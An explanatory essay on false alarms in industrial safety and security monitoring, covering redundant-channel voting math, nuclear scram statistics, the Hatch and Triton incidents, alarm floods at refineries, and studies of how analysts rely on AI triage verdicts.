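Suppose each channel in a 2oo3 system gives s false trip signals a year, and technicians take R years to notice and repair each fault. The first false signal can come from any of the three channels, which happens 3s times a year. The plant then trips if either of the other two gives a false signal before the repair is finished, which has a probability of about 2sR. The system therefore causes about 6s²R spurious trips a year.

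A channel can also fail silently, so that it would not respond to a real emergency. Let u be the rate of such failures per year and T the time between tests, which reveal them. Just after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is zero, and by the next test it has grown to about uT, so the average is uT/2. For two channels to have failed together, the chance grows with the square of the time, and its average is (uT)²/3. These are the usual approximations for small rates:

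| Voting | Spurious trips a year | Average chance of failing on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | s | uT/2 |
| 1oo2 | 2s | (uT)²/3 |
| 2oo2 | 2s²R | uT |
| 2oo3 | 6s²R | (uT)² |

Adding a second channel always makes either missed shutdowns or false shutdowns rarer and doubles the other. Only adding a third channel makes both rarer than they are with a single channel, which is why plants pay for it.

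If each channel trips spuriously 0.1 times a year and takes 24 hours (0.00274 years) to repair, a two-out-of-three (2oo3) system has 6 × 0.1² × 0.00274 = 0.00016 spurious trips a year, or one in about 6,100 years. This example also assumes that each channel fails silently once in 50 years on average and is tested every year.

That figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that affects all the channels at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply or a technician making the same calibration mistake on each. These common-cause failures alone produce 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 spurious trips a year. The table compares the results with and without them.

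| Voting | Spurious trips, independent channels | Spurious trips, 5% common cause | Failures on demand, independent channels | Failures on demand, 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1oo2 | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2oo2 | 1 in 18,000 years | 1 in 198 years | 1 in 50 | 1 in 51 |
| 2oo3 | 1 in 6,100 years | 1 in 194 years | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,200 |

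Common causes account for 97% of the spurious trips that remain in the 2oo3 system. Halving the repair time would lengthen the interval between these trips only from 194 years to about 197, whereas cutting the common-cause share of failures from 5% to 1% would lengthen it to about 860. In this example, common causes produce most of the spurious trips once they make up more than about one failure in 600.

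Prompt repair also matters. If a false signal on one channel goes unnoticed for a month, the rate of trips from independent false signals rises to 0.005 a year, equal to the rate from common causes.

The proportion of trips that are false also depends on how often real emergencies occur. If one occurs every ten years, half of a single channel's trips are false, compared with about 5% of trips from the 2oo3 system with common causes. If one occurs only every hundred years, a third of the 2oo3 system's trips are false, even though its sensors are the same.

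A technician's slip caused a shared fault of this kind at a US nuclear plant. Many US boiling-water reactors have two pairs of channels and scram only if at least one channel in each pair trips. A *Licensee Event Report (LER)* from the 1990s, the type of incident report that plants file with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a technician who bumped a valve handle while calibrating an instrument. Pressure dropped in a line that served channels in both pairs, and both pairs falsely registered a low water level.

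### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. It treats the two errors very differently.

The plant's owner analyzes each hazard and assigns the protective function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, which limits how often the function may fail to trip the plant when needed. At level 1, it may fail in between one in 100 and one in 10 of those cases. Each further level is ten times stricter. Level 3 also requires equipment that still works after one dangerous hardware fault, which rules out a single channel (1oo1) and two channels that must both signal a trip (2oo2).

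The 2oo3 sensors in the example, with common-cause failures included, fall within level 3. But the limit applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, and valves often contribute most of the risk. If the sensors act on a single valve that fails to close once in 100 demands, the whole function just misses level 2.

The standard sets no numerical limit on spurious trips. The owner must specify the highest acceptable rate for each function and investigate the causes of spurious trips once the plant is running. A function that trips needlessly every month could comply if its specification allowed that rate.

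It makes some sense to regulate needless shutdowns less strictly than missed ones. The owner pays for most of a needless shutdown and so has reason to avoid it without a rule, while a missed one can kill workers and neighbors. The argument is weaker if a needless shutdown is itself dangerous. Data-center owners are in the opposite position, since a needless disconnection costs them little and may harm everyone else on the grid.

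### Scrams per 7,000 hours

The NRC's main measure is the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours, the hours in which a reactor sustains a chain reaction. A reactor that runs 80% of the time is critical for about 7,000 hours a year, so the figure is close to scrams per reactor per year. Counting only critical hours keeps a plant from looking safer because it was closed for repairs and could not scram. The measure covers both manual and automatic scrams, according to Tim Riti's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (2026) for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

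According to industry figures, the median US reactor had about seven automatic scrams per 7,000 critical hours in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. Automatic and manual scrams together peaked at 69 in 2013 and averaged 41 a year over the last five full years, NukeWorker reports. With about 94 reactors running roughly 92% of the time, that is about 0.4 per 7,000 critical hours. Operators initiated 314 of the 774 scrams since 2011, so the rate for automatic scrams alone is probably nearer 0.2. The NRC's thresholds for closer oversight are 3, 6 and 25 scrams per 7,000 critical hours, according to its *Performance Indicators*, so the median reactor of 1980 would have exceeded the second.

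After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, utilities founded an institute that compared their plants' performance. They also replaced controls in which one failure could stop the plant, widened the margins between normal readings and trip settings, and tested protection channels less often at full power, since a test leaves a channel out of service or already tripped. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these changes, and equipment, training and management all improved at the same time.

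Many scrams still begin with problems in the feedwater system, which pumps in water to replace the steam that drives the turbine. Idaho National Laboratory examined five years of reactor trips and traced 27 to feedwater control. Its suggestions include redundant controls, an automatic response when a feedwater pump trips, and backup air supplies for the valves. All of these would prevent the emergency without changing the protection system.

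The scram rate is a poor guide to false alarms because it counts all unplanned scrams, including correct ones such as those that follow a feedwater pump failure. NRC reporting rules distinguish valid actuations, which respond to real plant conditions, from invalid ones, but the scram rate includes both. The fall in the rate since 1980 probably reflects fewer real disturbances as well as fewer false signals. If disturbances fell faster than false signals, the share of scrams that are needless has risen, as the needless share of relay operations on the power grid does in seasons with few faults.

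An indicator can also influence the people it measures. Riti recalls concern that an earlier indicator, which counted scrams with a loss of normal cooling, could affect operators' decisions. A control-room crew should not have to consider how a shutdown will affect the statistics. The NRC inspects every unplanned scram in any case.

Process plants have no public equivalent of these figures. Oil companies pool failure data in a database called OREDA, but it gives rates for individual devices, such as how often a valve closes by itself, not for whole plants. The same device rate can lead to very different plant rates. A plant with 200 protective functions, each with one channel that trips falsely every ten years, would have 20 spurious trips a year. With two-out-of-three voting and a 5% common-cause share, it would have about one.

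### What a needless shutdown costs

In the fall of 2025, US reactors had 38 unplanned outages, 22 of them scrams, which kept them offline for 171 reactor-days, or an average of 4.5 days per outage, according to NukeWorker's *Fall 2025 recap*. The 11 days mentioned earlier is longer because it includes the time needed to return to full power. For a 1,000 MW reactor selling at an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour, 4.5 days offline means about $4.3 million in lost sales. The earthquake-warning study by Minson and colleagues cites a cost of more than $250 million for an emergency shutdown. The reactor would have to stay off for about 260 days to lose that much in sales, so the larger figure cannot describe an ordinary scram.

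After the chain reaction stops, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 6% of full thermal power in the first seconds, or some 170 MW in a reactor that produces 2,800 MW of heat. Pumps have to remove this decay heat for days, and a scram often disturbs the systems that do it. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 24, 2019* (2019) describes a shutdown in which the plant's electrical supply failed to switch over after the turbine stopped. The reactor lost its normal feedwater, and operators had to keep the water level up with a backup system.

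Restarting has its own difficulties. In February 2026, operators manually tripped a reactor at 1% power during startup because equipment outside the reactor was not responding as expected, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 27, 2026* (2026). During a refinery startup, workers heat, fill and pressurize equipment by hand, while many readings are outside their normal range and some alarms are of little use. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance. Spurious trips add to the number of restarts, although one did not cause the restart at Texas City.

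Those hazards belong in C, the break-even rule's term for the harm from a needless action. Suppose a needless shutdown costs $5 million in lost production and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion accident during the shutdown or restart. The expected accident cost is $1 million, which raises C by a fifth. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, accidents would account for most of C, and an owner who counted only lost production would accept too many false trips.

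### The Hatch reactor, 7 March 2008

On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on a computer on the business network at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's control systems, and the update was meant to synchronize data between the two. When the computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system, and the Unit 2 reactor scrammed from full power and stayed shut down for 48 hours. According to *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008), the safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water, which would make the scram a false positive.

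The plant's own notice, filed the same afternoon, contradicts this. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records a real loss of feedwater and a real fall in the water level.

| Water level, in inches relative to instrument zero | Event |
|---|---|
| +3 | The reactor scrams |
| −35 | Two emergency systems start pumping water in |
| about −60 | Lowest level reached |
| about −150 | Top of the fuel, still covered throughout |

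The two accounts are consistent if the reset caused the control system to cut off the feedwater by mistake, and the protection system then correctly detected the falling water level and shut the reactor down. This is an inference, because the notice lists the cause of the feedwater loss as still under investigation, but the level readings leave little doubt that the trip was genuine.

Engineers who believed the trip was false might have added a delay or lowered the trip level, and in the next real loss of feedwater the reactor would then have shut down with less water above the fuel. The fault was in the link between the business and control networks. Carrie Phillips, a spokeswoman for the plant's operator, Southern Company, told Krebs that technicians already knew of the two-way communication but had not yet acted on it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that a restart would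 affect the control system. Southern then physically removed the connections.

The flow from one of the two emergency systems oscillated, then steadied after operators took manual control. The protection system had acted without approval in the first seconds, and operators corrected its backup in the minutes that followed.

### The Petro Rabigh refinery, June and August 2017

On a Saturday in June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The controller was a Triconex unit made by Schneider Electric. Everything else appeared to be working normally, according to E&E News, an energy news service. Engineers examined the controller and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

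On 4 August (7 August in other accounts), safety controllers again shut down part of the complex, and again the control-room staff could see nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators found malware, later named Triton, written to reprogram the safety controllers. The attackers had reached an engineering workstation connected to the controllers and tried to load their own code. Each controller runs the same program on redundant processors and compares the results. The copies failed that check, so the controllers went to their safe state and stopped the process, according to a report by the security company FireEye quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017).

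Whether this was a false trip depends on what the controllers were meant to detect. No pressure or temperature was dangerous, but the trip was a correct warning that the safety system could no longer be trusted. According to Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide, and explosions were also possible. The attackers probably did not intend the shutdowns, which were the first sign of the intrusion that anyone at the plant followed up on.

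The plant treated the June shutdown as an ordinary malfunction. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Gutmanis blames Schneider, saying that it attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure and so gave the attackers another two months in the network. Martin Giles (2019), writing in MIT Technology Review, also says the first outage was mistakenly put down to a mechanical glitch. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. It said that the customer removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that cutting their power had erased their memory, including any trace of an attack. Schneider said it found no fault and returned them. E&E News, however, reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests at the plant.

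Base rates favored the ordinary explanation, because controllers fail regularly and no one had publicly documented malware in a safety controller before. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one unexplained shutdown in 10,000 is an attack. Suppose also that the laboratory finds a defect in four out of five controllers that fail for ordinary reasons, but never in one that stopped because of malware. Finding no defect then multiplies the odds of an attack by five, to about 1 in 2,000, so the ordinary explanation is still almost certainly right.

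Even if the chance of an intruder was only 1 in 2,000, not investigating further was a poor decision. If a search of the network logs cost $20,000, it would have been worthwhile as long as catching an intruder saved more than $40 million. The August shutdown lasted more than a week. The company sells over $9 billion of products a year, or about $170 million a week, although only part of the complex stopped. Investigators later found remote sessions from the office network to engineering workstations, and the plant's antivirus software had flagged Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool. If only one plant in 100 had such traces for innocent reasons, finding them would have raised the chance of an intruder to about 1 in 20.

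Voting offered no protection against Triton, because three processors running the same malicious code would have produced the same output. This amounts to a common-cause share of 100%. Gutmanis counted six infected controllers, all of which might have failed to act in an emergency if the attackers had avoided their coding error. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required owners to assess the security of their safety systems, but the standard's failure rates describe random faults and are not useful for estimating the risk of a deliberate attack.

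The US Justice Department later charged Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defense ministry research institute, with conspiring to install the malware, Hart Energy reported when prosecutors unsealed the indictment in 2022.

The attackers could overwrite only controllers whose physical key switch was in the "program" position, which lets engineers load new code. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key and lock it away, and to have operators' screens show an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. Engineers rarely reprogram safety controllers and normally schedule the work, so an operator can check nearly every alarm against the maintenance plan within a minute, without stopping anything.

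## How people respond when most alarms are false

An operator who receives an occasional alarm about a key switch can check each one within a minute. When something goes wrong in a refinery, alarms may arrive every two or three seconds, and a security analyst may face thousands a day, almost all of them harmless. Asking a person before acting helps only if that person can identify the real alarms before the damage happens.

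### The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

In 1994, lightning started a fire at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from the flare system and exploded, injuring 26 people.

Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traced the release to the outlet valve of a process vessel. The valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open, and pumps kept filling the vessel. Once the vessel was full, liquid left through the relief valves toward the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. The liquid overfilled a drum on the way, and the drum's outlet pipe broke.

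In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. They did not work out that the vessel had no outlet or that the flare drum was filling. Comparing what entered the vessel with what left it would have revealed the closed valve, but their screens gave no overview of the process. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the lack of an overview among the failings, along with too many alarms, inadequate maintenance, and attempts to keep the unit running when it needed to shut down.

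Most of the 275 alarms were probably correct, with readings that really were outside their limits, because one blocked vessel disturbs the pressures, levels and flows around it. The operators needed to know about one closed valve, but hundreds of correct alarms about its consequences hid it from them. About 87% of the alarms configured in the control system had high priority, so the priorities did little to help the operators choose where to look.

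HSE recommended that screens give an overview of the process, that operators be able to distinguish safety-critical alarms from others, and that plants limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety not depend on an operator responding to a control system alarm. For a vessel that is filling with no outflow, the usual alternative is an automatic shutdown.

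### One alarm every ten minutes

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and released a fourth edition in late 2024, according to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart use similar limits. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects them:

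| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Share of alarms with the highest priority | about 5% | no fixed limit |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. By the usual rule, it begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The target of one alarm every ten minutes is based on the time an operator needs to assess the problem, correct it and see the reading recover.

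On 20 September 2022, a vapor cloud ignited at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and killed two workers who had released the contents of a vessel onto the ground. Naphtha, a light and flammable liquid, had overflowed into the fuel gas system. The control-room operators had been in an alarm flood for nearly 12 hours and had received 3,712 alarms, an average of about 52 every ten minutes, according to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*. In the worst ten minutes they received 281 alarms, according to AIHA (2024), an association of occupational hygienists. That is one every 2.1 seconds, slightly faster than at Milford Haven 28 years earlier.

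The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) concluded that the alarms contributed to delays and errors in the response to the overflow. According to the CSB's *Board Action Report* (2025), the refinery's present owner has since adopted EEMUA 191's guidance and reviews every ten-minute period in which a console receives more than a set number of alarms.

Long floods of alarms also occur outside accidents. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms on an ordinary day, compared with a target maximum of 144. Investigators there once counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift.

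The benchmarks include both true and false alarms, so a console could meet the target with six alarms an hour that are all false. As a separate principle, HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should be relevant to the operator and have a defined response, with enough time to carry it out. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that where alarm rates are poor even in stable operation, operators stop believing the alarms and get into the habit of ignoring them.

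### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

In a laboratory experiment published in 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, answering about a quarter of them if a quarter were true. Most of the others answered all of the alarms or none.

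Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 25 of every 100 alarms are true, a needless response loses 1 unit and a justified one saves 10. Responding is worthwhile on average when more than 1 in 11 alarms (about 9%) are true, so a person should answer all 100, for a net gain of 250 − 75 = 175. Someone who answers a random quarter of them gains only about 44. If 1% of alarms were true, matching would mean ignoring 99 of every 100 real emergencies.

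Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, distinguished two ways in which people depend on a warning system. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work while it is silent. In a 2007 experiment by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley, 32 students did a tracking task while an automatic aid helped them monitor a system for failures. Failures that the aid missed appeared to reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance and hurt overall performance more. Lowering an alarm threshold to catch more events may therefore make operators respond less to alarms and spend more time checking the instruments themselves.

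Wickens and Dixon also pooled 35 results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and fitted a line relating people's performance to the aid's reliability. By this estimate, people on average performed worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. When people were busy, they depended on the aid more, so its errors harmed their performance more.

The 70% figure, which designers often quote as a general minimum, does not transfer easily to rare events. Reliability here means the share of the aid's judgments that are correct, which can be high even when nearly every alarm is false. If one case in 1,000 is a threat, an aid that catches 90% of threats and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless cases would easily exceed 70% reliability. But a person who responded to alarms in proportion to how often they were true would ignore about eleven in every twelve.

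In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that had warned US air traffic controllers of a possible collision, 45% of them false. Controllers at the centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they were ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic on their own screens, so they could check the alerts themselves.

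In four experiments with 256 participants, published in 2014, Dietrich Manzey, Nina Gérard and Rebecca Wiczorek tested how being able to check alarms affects people's responses. When at most half the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most left a significant number unanswered. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced this effect, even when checking took effort, although workload from other tasks still made a difference. Low precision therefore does the most harm when operators have neither the evidence nor the time to check; at Milford Haven, they had 2.4 seconds per alarm.

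### Thousands of alerts a day

Security analysts can usually check whether an alert is false, because it comes with logs of what the computer did, but they lack time. They work in security operations centers (SOCs), where software compares records from across an organization with rules describing suspicious behavior. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) describes one center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. That is between two and 13 real attacks a day, with 9,999 other alerts for each one.

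*99% False Positives*, a 2022 interview study by Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic, takes its title from analysts' estimates, not from measured alarm rates. The 21 practitioners interviewed attributed most of these alarms to what they called benign triggers, in which the rule correctly detects the behavior it describes but the behavior has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running a remote-control tool. In the center with 0.01% true attacks, 49% of alerts were of this kind. A better sensor would not remove them, because the rule already detects the behavior correctly and the analyst still has to know that the administrator had a reason for it.

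In an earlier interview study by Faris Kokulu and colleagues, by contrast, most managers did not regard false positives as a major issue, though many complained of small budgets and too little automation, according to Morin and Moore's *Towards Cost-Balanced Intrusion Detection in OT Environments*. Managers do not work through the alert queue themselves, which may explain part of the difference. They can also keep the queue short by raising thresholds or leaving alerts unread, and false positives then stop being a visible problem.

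Many security teams leave alerts unhandled. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of teams in a 2025 survey could not keep up, and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organizations. A survey of 1,450 security staff by Vectra AI, which sells detection software, found about the same daily number and put the share left unhandled at 63%. Both sets of figures are based on staff's own reports.

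New detectors can add to the alarm load. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, ran five research systems on data from the customers of a large technology company. With no attack under way but ordinary activity constantly changing, three of the five flagged more than 23% of harmless items. In a simpler test, one system found 42 of 44 malicious items but raised about 2,800 false alarms, while another raised about three and found one malicious item. The team's filter cut a false positive rate of about 25% to about 10%, which saved two-thirds of the manual effort.

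Morin and Moore estimated from industry reports that an analyst reads 8.5 alerts an hour, or one every seven minutes, which at US salaries costs $9.89 per alert. They then modeled an electric utility that receives 2,000 alerts a day and loses power briefly if it misses an attack. For Dallas, where they estimated that such an outage would cost households about $2.2 million, reading alerts pays for itself if at least one in about 226,000 is real. For the small city of Claremore, Oklahoma, at least one in about 3,000 must be real. When the yearly chance of an attack on Claremore was 10% or less, the cheapest policy was to employ no analysts and read no alerts.

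A needless check does far less harm than a needless shutdown, so people can reasonably examine alerts whose precision is too low to justify any automatic action. In the model, if an attack on Dallas is almost certain within the year, three analysts work with a budget that covers about 41,000 false alerts. The model assumes that they would recognize the real alert, but the experiments on matching give little reason to expect that they would after 41,000 harmless ones.

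### Exclusions that stay

Analysts who cannot keep up with alerts often add an exclusion to the rule that produces the false alarms, a condition under which it no longer raises an alert. Dhananjeyan and U studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public library of detection rules. One of its rules raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of the antivirus program Defender. Defender upgrades remove and re-create those tasks, so each upgrade set off the rule. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded every deletion by a computer's own account, which stopped the alerts from upgrades but also those from any attacker deleting tasks through such an account.

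Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The researchers estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. When they checked a sample of these changes by hand, the software that identified them was correct about 83% of the time. The counts are therefore approximate, but errors of that size would not reverse a ratio of more than five to one.

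An exclusion does the most damage when no other rule detects the same technique. In the library, 84 of the 329 attack techniques each had only one rule to detect them, yet exclusions on those rules lasted as long as any others. An attacker without special privileges could also exploit 64% of the exclusions that name a file or folder, just by giving a program the right filename.

Dhananjeyan and U do not blame the maintainers, because most exclusions were reasonable when they were written. Someone dealing with false alarms has a reason to add an exclusion, but removing one requires finding out why it was added and whether that reason still holds, and nobody has that job. In a control room, an operator may "shelve" a nuisance alarm, but under ISA-18.2 the control system limits how long it stays shelved, and the alarm then returns. The SigmaHQ rules had no such time limit. The library contains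 the rules but no record of what happened at the companies that used them, so it cannot show how many attacks the exclusions have hidden.

### When the software reports no threat

An AI system can read every alert and give the analyst a verdict, so the question becomes whether people believe the software rather than the alarms. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, an article on a Russian security news site, reported in October that analysts whom an AI had told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts without its advice. The figures match those of a trial at Microsoft, which is very probably the source. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, describes how that trial worked.

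In the trial, 167 professional analysts each reviewed 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious and decided which were malicious. One group of 52 worked unaided, a second group of 56 saw the verdicts and reasoning of Microsoft's AI agent, and a third saw the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI was involved. The agent had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono reversed some verdicts and wrote plausible reasons for the false ones. Each analyst who saw the verdicts had 20 emails marked "not malicious" and five marked "malicious", with one error in each set. Bono had told these analysts that about 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of the "malicious" ones were correct.

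| Agent's verdict | Truth | Analysts' error | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not malicious | Malicious | Missed the threat | 17% | 46% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | Flagged it needlessly | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious | Malicious | Missed the threat | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious | Harmless | Flagged it needlessly | 48% | 54% |

The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In Meyer's terms, the agent hardly changed how often the analysts complied with its warnings, but it made them rely much more on its silence.

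That reliance was reasonable under the trial's scoring, which gave analysts four points for identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one. Among the 20 emails marked harmless, the verdicts saved each analyst about four needless flags (19 × 21%) but led to an average of 0.29 more missed threats. Following the agent was therefore the better policy if a missed threat was less than about 14 times as harmful as a needless flag. At a company where a single stolen password can lead to a break-in, a missed threat could easily be more than 14 times as harmful.

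Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono argues that the trial supports this, because analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. But analysts in the trial still caught 54% of the threats the agent had mislabeled, and they would have caught none if those emails had been closed automatically. Bono works for Microsoft, and the analysts knew the agent's error rates in advance, which customers may not.

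Evidence from a working SOC is consistent with the trial. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafted verdicts for analysts. The assistant and the analysts disagreed outright on seven tickets, all of which the assistant had called malicious and the analyst closed as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had found a sample of known malware in the alert's reference notes and reported it as if it were on the company's computer. The paper presents the disagreements as a sign that analysts were not trusting the assistant blindly. However, no analyst overruled a benign verdict in any of the seven, which is the direction in which Bono's analysts went wrong.

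A language model can often be wrong when it judges an alert harmless. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model reviewed every alert from a detection system in two-day test runs. It cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about 3, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which the evidence it read included part of an attack. Of the 39 attacks that the detector had caught, 12 to 17 no longer appeared in the analysts' queue.

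### How often and how fast people get it right

A person who reviews alarms acts as another detector, with their own detection rate D and false positive rate F, so their approval multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by D/F.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, cites operational data in which experienced analysts under time pressure catch 85–90% of true threats and reject 70–80% of false alarms. The paper gives no source for these data. In 794 cases, its own agent caught a larger share of threats and rejected a similar share of false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models the effect of human review instead of measuring it, and assumes analysts are much more accurate than those in the *SIR-Bench* data.

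| Reviewer | Real threats kept | False alarms kept | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing analysts without AI (Microsoft trial) | 82% | 35% | 2.3 |
| Experienced analysts (operational data) | 85–90% | 20–30% | 3 to 4.5 |
| AI investigation agent | 97% | 27% | 3.7 |
| Language model closing alerts | 47–64% | 8–10% | 5 to 8 |
| Analysts as the model assumes | 90% | about 5% | 18 |

The rows give only a sense of scale, because these reviewers judged different material and can't be ranked against each other. If 1% of alarms are true before review, about 4% of those approved by the best of the experienced analysts are true, or 15% if the model's assumption holds. In the center where 0.01% of alerts were attacks, a multiplier of 4.5 leaves about one true alert in 2,200. Approval by one hurried analyst is therefore far from enough to make drastic action on such alerts safe.

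In the model, sending every alarm to an analyst cuts the false alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also lowers detection from 97.1% to 88.5% because analysts reject one real threat in ten. If analysts let through 20–30% of false alarms, detection would fall by the same amount, but the false alarm rate would drop only to about 3–4%.

The multiplier can be much higher when the reviewer has conclusive independent evidence, such as a maintenance plan that explains the alarm or a phone call to the employee whose account shows unusual activity. The reviewers in the table mostly had only the records in front of them.

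The unaided analysts in the Microsoft trial took about two minutes per email. Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but an analyst would then have opened and judged 25 emails in under a minute, so the unit is presumably minutes. Morin and Moore estimate seven minutes per security alert, and the alarm standards allow a refinery operator ten minutes, including the time to correct the fault. A protective relay and its breaker need about a tenth of a second.

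An alert can wait in the queue for longer than it takes to review. If each review takes seven minutes, 3,000 alerts a day would occupy 44 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A team of ten would read fewer than a quarter of them, so if the queue is unsorted, they would probably not read the alert for a real attack that day.

The AI agent in Bono's trial helped analysts most by sorting the queue. When its verdicts were correct, analysts who used it found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, and 83% of that gain came from not reading the emails it had marked harmless. When Bono assumed that the agent missed one malicious email in five, analysts still found more per minute, but the share of threats they caught fell from 79% to 70%. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the difference was four percentage points and could have been chance, but the groups of about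 50 people were too small to rule out a real loss of that size.

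## Suspected cyberattacks that were not

Bono could score the analysts in the phishing trial because he already knew which emails were malicious. A utility that suspects an attack on its operational technology (OT) usually has only an odd log entry or a broken machine as evidence, and its staff have usually never seen such an attack. Three times between 2011 and 2021, officials announced or leaked news of an attack on an American utility, and investigators later could not confirm it.

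| Case | Signal | Who called it an attack | When officials cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | A login from Russia, found after a pump failed | A repair company, then a state intelligence center | 13 days after the state's report |
| Burlington Electric, 2016 | A laptop's contact with a suspicious internet address | Anonymous federal officials | 1 day later for the grid, 3 days for the Russian link |
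| Oldsmar water plant, 2021 | A chemical setting 111 times too high | The county sheriff | 2 years later |

### A login from Russia, Illinois, 2011

On 8 November 2011, the Curran-Gardner Public Water District near Springfield, Illinois, noticed problems with the system that controls its pumps remotely. One pump had burned out. According to a leaked state report, which Krebs on Security covered, a repair company read the logs and concluded that someone had hacked the system from Russia. The login had used the name of one of the district's contractors.

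The district told a state agency, and on 10 November the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center circulated a report of a "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that the intruder had switched the control system on and off until the pump failed. Joe Weiss, a control-system security consultant, made the report public, and the press described the incident as possibly the first successful cyberattack on US infrastructure.

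ICS-CERT, the federal team that responds to such incidents, learned of the report on 16 November and sent investigators to the plant. According to its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, the investigators and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen credentials or malicious traffic from Russia.

The login came from Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the system. He was on vacation in Russia in June when someone from the district phoned and asked him to check some data, and he logged in and gave advice without mentioning where he was. His name was in the log, but investigators assumed that someone had stolen his password. Mimlitz told the Associated Press (2011) that "a quick and simple phone call to me" would have settled the matter.

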